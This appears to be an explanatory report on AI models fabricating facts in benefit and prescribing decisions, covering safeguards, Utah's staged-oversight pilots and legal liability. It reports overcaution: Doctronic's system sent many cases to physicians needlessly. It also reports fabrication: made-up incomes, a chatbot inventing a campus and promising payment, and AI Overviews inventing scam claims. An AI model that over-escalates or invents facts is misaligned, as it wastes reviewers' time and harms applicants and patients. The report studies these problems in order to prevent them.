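Where no record exists, the office needs to know that the documents arrived. A program can check that the file isn't blank, that no pages have gone missing since the upload, and that the text fits within the model's limit. If a check fails, the case stops and the applicant is asked for another copy. The model then never receives a question about a missing image, so it doesn't matter how readily it would answer one. A page with glare across the pay line would still pass all these checks.

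### What the model may return

For such a page, the model must be allowed to answer "not found". That alone is not enough, since GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions about missing images when the output requirements were lenient. The next step must also handle the blank correctly, because some software turns an empty number field into 0, and an income of 0 would qualify almost anyone. Every "not found" should therefore go to a clerk or back to the applicant, never to the income rule.

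When the model finds an income, it should also return the exact line the figure came from, such as "Gross pay this month 1,200.00". A program should then search for that line in the applicant's documents only, because the model might have copied a sample from its instructions. The search will usually fail if the model invented the line. Requiring the whole line, including its label, also makes it harder to mistake the year's total for a month's pay.

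As a rough guide, rejecting every value with no location in the document would have caught about 56% of the wrong values in the receipt study described earlier, and held back 23% of the right ones. The check would probably work better on clean payslips. Kim and colleagues' combination of a lookup program and a model did much better on references.

A matching quotation shows only that the words appear in the searched text. The payslip may still belong to someone else, or the OCR may have misread it before the search.

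Arithmetic can catch some errors that a quotation check misses. Suppose a March payslip shows gross pay of 1,200 dollars, deductions of 150, net pay of 1,050 and gross pay of 3,600 for the year so far. If the model returns 3,600 as the monthly income, the figure is plausible and passes the quotation check because it is on the page, but 3,600 minus 150 is not 1,050. Given a blank page, though, a model can make up four numbers that add up. A deposit of 1,050 on the bank statement is better evidence because it comes from another document. A failed check should send the case to a clerk, because correct figures can also fail if, say, a February pay rise means the yearly total is not three times the March pay.

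Formal verification extends this to the decision itself. Someone writes the benefit rules in a logical language, and a program proves whether a conclusion follows from them. The office could use it to stop a letter refusing benefits to someone whose recorded income is below the limit. But the program doesn't check whether the recorded income is correct, so a made-up figure of 2,150 leads to a valid proof of the wrong decision. If a model translated the regulations into logic, a person also has to check the translation.

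Rules work best when the right answer must come from a closed list. A program can stop a model from naming a drug or benefit category that doesn't exist, but not from choosing the wrong one.

### From the value to the decision

Extracting the facts and judging the case should be separate steps, and no later step should fill gaps that the extraction left. The VA's tool did separate the two, but its second pass replaced "not found" with an assumption about ceiling lifts. In the benefits office, a fixed rule can judge the case, which removes this failure. When a judgement can't be reduced to a rule, such as whether a contract matters to patients, the second step should have to cite an extracted fact for each reason it gives, and a program should stop the case if that fact is missing.

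For every value, the office should store the file, page, and quoted line it came from, along with the versions of the model and prompt that produced it. A clerk can then see the pay line beside the figure, and the office can find related errors later, although storing this information doesn't prevent fabrications.

Before a refusal takes effect, the office can write to the applicant: "We have read your monthly income as 2,150 dollars. If this is wrong, tell us within 14 days." The applicant knows the true figure and has a strong reason to correct a wrong one. For people who already receive the benefit, payments should continue during the wait. The letter won't help anyone who doesn't open it or can't read it, and it does little about wrongful approvals, since few people will report that their recorded income is too low.

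The last measure is a permanent random audit. Suppose clerks check 500 automated cases a month, which takes about 42 hours, and usually find five fabrications. The office decides to return to full review if they find 11 or more. If the fabrication rate stayed at 1%, chance alone would trigger a full review in about 1% of months. If the rate tripled to 3%, the audit would trigger one in the first month about 88% of the time. If the rate only doubled, that chance would be about 42%, so a moderate deterioration could go unnoticed for a month or two.

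### Utah's acne prescriptions

An office that has built these measures still has to decide how quickly to reduce human review. Utah is testing one approach in a one-year pilot, which the company Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026, where an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients and prescribe* (2026), the patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, then the system scores the acne's severity and recommends treatment from a list of eight options.

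It is unclear whether the pilot uses a generative model. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that the system can't improvise treatments and only selects from preapproved pathways, using facial images and structured clinical data. An ordinary classifier could do that. Simplify's *Nolla Health*, a company profile on a job site, mentions "Vision Transformers and multimodal models", but vision transformers analyze images and need not generate anything. The profile also describes an earlier service, in which clinicians reviewed every plan. The pilot is therefore a useful example of staged oversight, but it may reveal nothing about fabrication.

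ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone later | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

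The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same three kinds of review, but press accounts vary. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives about 500 patients for the second stage alone, while TechSpot gives 400. If the first two stages run for their minimum lengths, the third could begin on 28 December 2026.

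### What a clean stage would prove

If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the bound would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If each physician misses 40% of errors, as the benefits office's clerks do in the earlier example, and the two in the first stage miss them independently, together they would catch 84%. The first bound would then be 3/84, or 3.6%. The single reviewer of the next 400 cases would catch 60%, so the 500 cases would count as only 324 and the second bound would rise to 0.9%. If the physicians tend to overlook the same errors, both bounds are higher still.

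For Nolla to advance, the state requires at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the system, and no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women and people with severe acne. The company says there must also be no serious adverse events and that the state must approve each move in writing. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the Wilson interval for the true disagreement rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. With 25 in 500, it is 3.4% to 7.3%.

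A 95% threshold applied to only 100 cases is also a noisy test. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time. The state's FAQ refers to evidence from "hundreds of cases" before a pilot may leave the first stage. That would reduce the role of chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a stage of 100 patients.

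Only patients who should have triggered a hard stop can test the requirement that none be missed, so the test is weaker than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered one, a perfect record is consistent with a system that misses up to 26% of such patients. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate for small samples.) The office could test its own stops more thoroughly by feeding the pipeline several hundred blank or conflicting files.

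An older Utah pilot shows that the agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians reviewed every recommendation in the first phase. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after a second physician looked at those cases, at least one of the two had approved 97% of the recommendations. The system would meet a 95% threshold only if approval by either physician counted as agreement. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations,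 and the state has begun an independent review.

More importantly for detecting fabrication, the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the system had made up a blood pressure reading, a physician could still have been right to agree with the renewal based on the information shown. A high agreement rate is evidence of good judgement, but invented facts can be found only by checking with the patient or the original record.

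The Doctronic results also show how often excess caution takes up a physician's time. The system passed 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those escalations, or nearly 9% of all cases, overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, but the state said it was in no hurry for that to happen. Any such tuning should restart the count of clean cases.

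### Sampling and later changes

By the third stage, a fixed 10% sample may be too small or larger than necessary, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases are checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. If Nolla issued 300 prescriptions in a month, a reviewer would check 30. If an update introduced an error into 2% of prescriptions, a sample of 30 would have a 45% chance of including at least one faulty prescription, compared with 98% for a sample of 200. Under the same rule, the benefits office would check 5,000 cases, ten times as many as in the audit above.

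Each stage also has to include enough cases of each kind. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's original plan as real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000. Previously, 250 filled prescriptions across all medication groups were enough to complete the first stage, so a group with ten prescriptions could have advanced with almost no evidence. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group before that group can advance. If review finds no errors among them, the record supports an upper bound of 1.2% on that group's error rate.

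Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an already accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes the programme will eventually include patients from the age of 13. A clean record with adults would not establish an upper limit on the risk to these younger patients. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), offers some protection because all parties must sign any change to the proposal that sets out the methods and safety protocols. Whether an update to the underlying model counts as such a change may depend on how specific the proposal is.

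Operators should also be able to tighten oversight again. In the application form in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to plan for "phase rollback" if performance declines. In the care pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses automated prescribing and returns every case to physicians. This is a good rule for accidents that somebody notices, but a family wrongly refused benefits may never complain, so the benefits office also needs a rollback trigger based on its audit.

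### A short list of permitted outcomes

Nolla's most effective safeguard may be the short list of drugs its system can order. The eight permitted treatments are first-line creams and gels such as topical tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state bars the system from ordering oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said the permitted treatments' side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. Even choosing at random from this list would do limited damage to a healthy adult with ordinary acne.

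The list helps much less when a patient doesn't belong in the pilot. If the rash isn't acne, none of the eight treatments may help, and the patient may lose weeks before seeing a doctor. The hard stops are meant to exclude unsuitable patients, but they can act only on the facts they receive. If a pregnant patient skips the question about pregnancy and a model fills in "no", the rule that excludes pregnant patients will let the case through. Every fact that a hard stop relies on should therefore come directly from the patient or a medical record, and a blank should stop the case.

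The benefits office has an even shorter list, with only approval and refusal on it, but a refusal can make a family lose its home. Nolla's patients are protected because every item on the list is mild. The office could get closer to this by letting the pipeline only approve applications or request another document, and leaving every refusal to a clerk. Made-up incomes would then cause wrongful approvals and delays, but no automatic refusals.

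Utah's AI office similarly says it is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would cause greater and less reversible harm. By that standard, acne cream is a sensible place to start, but success there would be weak evidence for automating decisions about rent.

### When a fabrication is found

Suppose an applicant appeals, and a clerk finds that the income of 2,150 came from a blank page. The office should first save the original upload and every stored value, then correct the file and send all similar cases to clerks while it looks for the cause. The stored values show where the number first appeared. In this example, an update to the upload software three months earlier had started blanking out some photographs.

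Next, the office has to find everyone else the fault affected. During those three months it processed 150,000 applications, and checking them all by hand at five minutes each would take 12,500 hours. If it kept the uploads and recorded which software version handled them, a program can pick out the blank pages in an afternoon. Say there are 1,200, and the model made up an income for 720 of them. With the proportions used earlier (80% of applicants below the limit, and a made-up income above it 30% of the time), the result is:

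| Outcome | Number of people | What the office owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | 173 | A new decision and back payments |
| Wrongful approval | 101 | A new decision, with care over past payments |
| Right decision, false income on file | 446 | A corrected record |

If one in 20 of those wrongly refused were to appeal, the office would hear from about nine. Waiting for appeals would leave more than 160 families without money they were entitled to.

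The photographs are still blank, so running the 720 files through the repaired pipeline isn't enough. The office has to get the true income from a payroll record, the employer or the applicant. It should handle refusals first, starting with anyone at risk of eviction. The letter should admit the error and give the false figure, so that the applicant can correct it anywhere else it has been used. The office should not require an appeal, whatever the law says about appeals.

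Wrongful approvals need more care, since the household may have spent the money in good faith. The office knows its own software caused the discrepancy, so it has no basis for treating it as fraud. Michigan's MiDAS system treated discrepancies as fraud on much weaker evidence.

The 446 false records are easy to forget because nobody lost anything. The office has to correct its own copy and every copy it sent elsewhere, including the one that next year's fraud check will use. An investigator will also need to know the old value and which decisions relied on it, so the office can't just overwrite the number.

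Finally, the office should add the blank photographs to the set of files it runs through the pipeline before every update, to check whether this fault has returned. The repair also resets the audit's count of clean cases to zero.

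## Legal duties and liability for decisions based on fabrications

An office that refuses an application because a model made up the applicant's income may have broken rules on accuracy, automated decisions or human oversight. Whether it also owes compensation is a separate question. A regulator can penalise an office even if its errors have not yet harmed anyone, and a family that loses its home because of an error may still have no right to damages.

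### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. A benefits office that built its own pipeline could truthfully declare 99% accuracy even if the pipeline made up 500 incomes a month.

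The robustness requirement fits fabrication better, because it requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. A failed upload is such a fault, so a pipeline that invents incomes when it receives blank pages could breach Article 15 even if its average accuracy is excellent. The cybersecurity requirement concerns outsiders who try to manipulate the system, so meeting it does little to prevent ordinary fabrication.

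Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and even trained reviewers follow a lot of faulty advice.

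These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards were late.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, employment and migration | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
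| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public benefits office that starts its pipeline in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design before then.

A supplier might also argue that its product isn't high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", and the Act's preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Reading an income off a payslip fits that description. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people or poses a significant risk to their rights, and a figure that automatically triggers a refusal seems to pose such a risk. The supplier makes this assessment itself, but it must document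 its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. If a model records an income of 2,150 dollars for an applicant who earns 1,200, the figure is inaccurate whether the model invented it or misread a digit, so the applicant doesn't have to prove how the error arose. Article 16 gives the applicant a right to have it corrected. Article 19 then requires the organisation to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the figure about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

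Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A government could therefore pass a law that lets the benefits office automate refusals.

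In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

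The ruling concerned a prediction about future payments, while an extracted income is supposed to be a fact. The reasoning could still apply if an outside company supplied the income figure and the office's clerks approved every refusal based on it. The clerks' approval would not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law on automated decisions. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not directly bind the offices that process food stamps (SNAP), because states run them.

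California's privacy regulator has rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They must notify people beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they analyse the output along with other relevant information, can interpret it, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not cover government agencies.

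Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The governor signed a lighter replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so involving a person at the end does not by itself avoid the law. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that people must receive a plain-language explanation that includes the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* also reports rights to correction and meaningful human review, and a duty to keep records for three years.

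Someone refused because of a fabrication would probably benefit more from an explanation and a right to correction than from the general risk-management duties that Colorado dropped. The start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

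### False statements to users

Most court rulings about invented output concern something a chatbot or search engine told a user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website" (quoted by GZERO Media). It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a generative model.

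In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a false claim that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, as Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the story was false, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

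A chatbot in China told a user about a university campus that did not exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued (for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service), and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Cai, the court found that the promise did not bind the company behind the chatbot because an AI system is not a legal person. It treated the chatbot as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault. It also found that the company was not at fault, given its warnings and safeguards, and that the user had shown no actual harm. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

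Two German courts ruled against companies in cases about their chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes one of the cases, in Hamm, where a cosmetic medicine company's chatbot falsely called the company's two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. A consumer organisation sued under the law on misleading advertising. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the claims, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

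The second case was about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It also linked the business to unrelated companies, a connection found in none of the cited web pages. On 28 May, the Munich court held that the overview was Google's own statement and not a display of other people's content (LG München I, 2026). Limiting Google's responsibility would have left a gap in legal protection, because the publishers could not sue the cited websites over claims they had never published.

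Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

| Case | What the claimant wanted | Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Result |
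|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, Canada | Money | Yes | The airline paid |
| *Walters*, US | Money | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Hangzhou, China | Money | Yes | The developer won |
| Hamm, Germany | An order to stop | No | The court granted it |
| Munich, Germany | An order to stop | No | The court granted most of it |

DLA Piper suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable for their website chatbots' statements. There is little evidence for this, since *Moffatt* depended on a lack of reasonable care and the German claimants did not ask for money. Differences in remedies also explain much of the apparent disagreement between Germany and China. The real disagreement is over warnings, which helped the companies in Georgia and Hangzhou. The Munich court gave little weight to users' general knowledge that AI makes mistakes, but it also found that the overview itself gave no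 sign of being unreliable, so a prominent warning might have changed its analysis.

A warning makes much less sense as a defence when a model is used to decide benefits claims. The user in Hangzhou could read the warning and check what the model said about the campus. A refused applicant never sees the model's output before it takes effect, so only a clerk, if there is one, could act on a warning.

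### Wrong decisions about people

Someone harmed by a decision usually wants it reversed, which is easier to get than compensation. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled an order that relied on non-existent cases without having to establish whether AI had invented them. A benefits applicant can likewise appeal by showing a payslip for 1,200 dollars. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) further protects Americans who already receive welfare by requiring a hearing before a state stops their payments. The US Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same right.

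Compensation is possible but slow. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud could sue the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to pay 20 million dollars, nearly a decade after the system began operating. MiDAS was not generative, but its case is closer to that of the benefits office than any of the chatbot cases are, because the state acted on false findings about people.

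The EU's new Product Liability Directive might offer an easier route. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas the Hangzhou court called a chatbot a service. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

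However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A patient injured because a model made up a dose could have a claim, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as a family losing 400 dollars a month in benefits. A company could also argue that the false output is information, which the directive does not count as a product. Courts will have to decide whether an invented dose is just bad information or a sign of defective software.

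### Haber's argument about replication

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Eldar Haber argues that these laws deal with single errors and miss how errors spread. When one lawyer misquotes a case, the mistake is isolated and someone will probably catch it. But a model can give the same invented case to lawyers at many firms, and the repetition looks like independent confirmation. Others then cite their work, until the error is accepted as established knowledge.

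Haber says the AI Act is designed for institutions, while much of the spread of fabrications begins with individual professionals who use tools such as ChatGPT. These professionals may legally count as deployers, but the Act has no provision for tracking the errors that enter their work. In US federal courts, judges can punish lawyers under Rule 11 for unsupported filings, but lawyers who were merely careless often escape serious consequences. Lawsuits come too late to stop an error from spreading.

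Haber proposes intervening at five stages. The last column of the table gives the closest existing duty that could apply to the benefits office.

| Stage | Haber's proposal | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Reduce errors in the model, for example with retrieval and fact-checking | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Containment | Make users confirm that they have checked an output before they use it | AI Act, Article 14 |
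| Control | Have courts, auditors and other reviewers catch errors before they become authoritative | Human review under the GDPR or Colorado's law |
| Mitigation | Track known errors and correct the decisions and records they affected | GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 |
| Resilience | Collect error reports in a national clearinghouse and update professional guidance every two years | AI Act reporting of serious incidents |

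Existing law does more to address the spread of false information than Haber suggests, at least for personal data. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the office to notify other organisations to which it disclosed a false income figure that the figure has been corrected. But this duty applies only after someone has corrected the original, and it covers only information about people. No equivalent duty applies when an invented court case spreads through legal databases.

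The law protects people less well when one fault affects many of them. In the earlier example, blank photographs led to made-up incomes for 720 applicants. If one of them appeals, the right to correction covers only that person's file. The accuracy principle probably obliges the office to look for the other 719, but those applicants can't demand a correction unless they know about the error. Haber's clearinghouse would help other offices recognise the same fault, though it would not by itself identify the people harmed.

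The evidence that errors spread in this way is incomplete. Haber found no Rule 11 sanctions for citing non-existent cases in federal decisions from 1980 to 2022, compared with more than 75 documented federal cases since 2023. These figures show that fabrications now reach courts often, but not that they survive and become accepted law. Haber acknowledges that the spread is hard to prove, because the known examples are the ones somebody caught, and offers no method for measuring it. The 104 package names that five models all invented are better evidence that different users can receive the same fabrication. Haber also cites a May 2025 news report to claim that errors increase as models improve, but the large gains in factual recall since then contradict this claim.

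Haber proposes protecting professionals from liability for some AI errors if they followed current guidance. This would encourage checking, but someone harmed despite the checks would have nobody to claim from unless the law provided another source of compensation.

### What a harmed person would have to prove

An applicant whom the office refused because a model made up their income must first find out about the false figure. In the EU, the GDPR gives people access to their data, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that they can also demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems, but the classification rules it depends on do not apply until December 2027. These rights help only people who suspect an error or ask for some other reason.

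An applicant can prove with a payslip that the income figure is wrong, but proving fault is much harder. The applicant may need to know whether the office tested the model on blank pages, ignored earlier complaints or had a reasonable check that failed. Only the office has that information, if it kept its records. Rerunning the model may produce a different figure, and an office with good safeguards could argue, as the developer did in Hangzhou, that it took reasonable care. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would bear the loss even though the error was undisputed.

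The GDPR makes it easier to claim compensation because the organisation is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. The claimant still has to show actual damage, since the Court of Justice held in 2023 that an infringement alone is not enough. Missed payments are simple to add up, but it is harder to prove that a family lost its home because of the refusal rather than debts it already had.

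The applicant also has to choose whom to sue. The office may blame the supplier of the extraction software, which may blame the developer of the model. DLA Piper writes that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The developer might also invoke Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Haber writes that no court has directly decided whether it covers text that a model generates.

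Finally, the applicant has to prove that the fabrication caused the refusal. This is easy under a fixed income limit, but if an officer weighed the whole file, the office can say it would have refused anyway. To argue otherwise, the applicant would probably need a copy of the summary the officer read.
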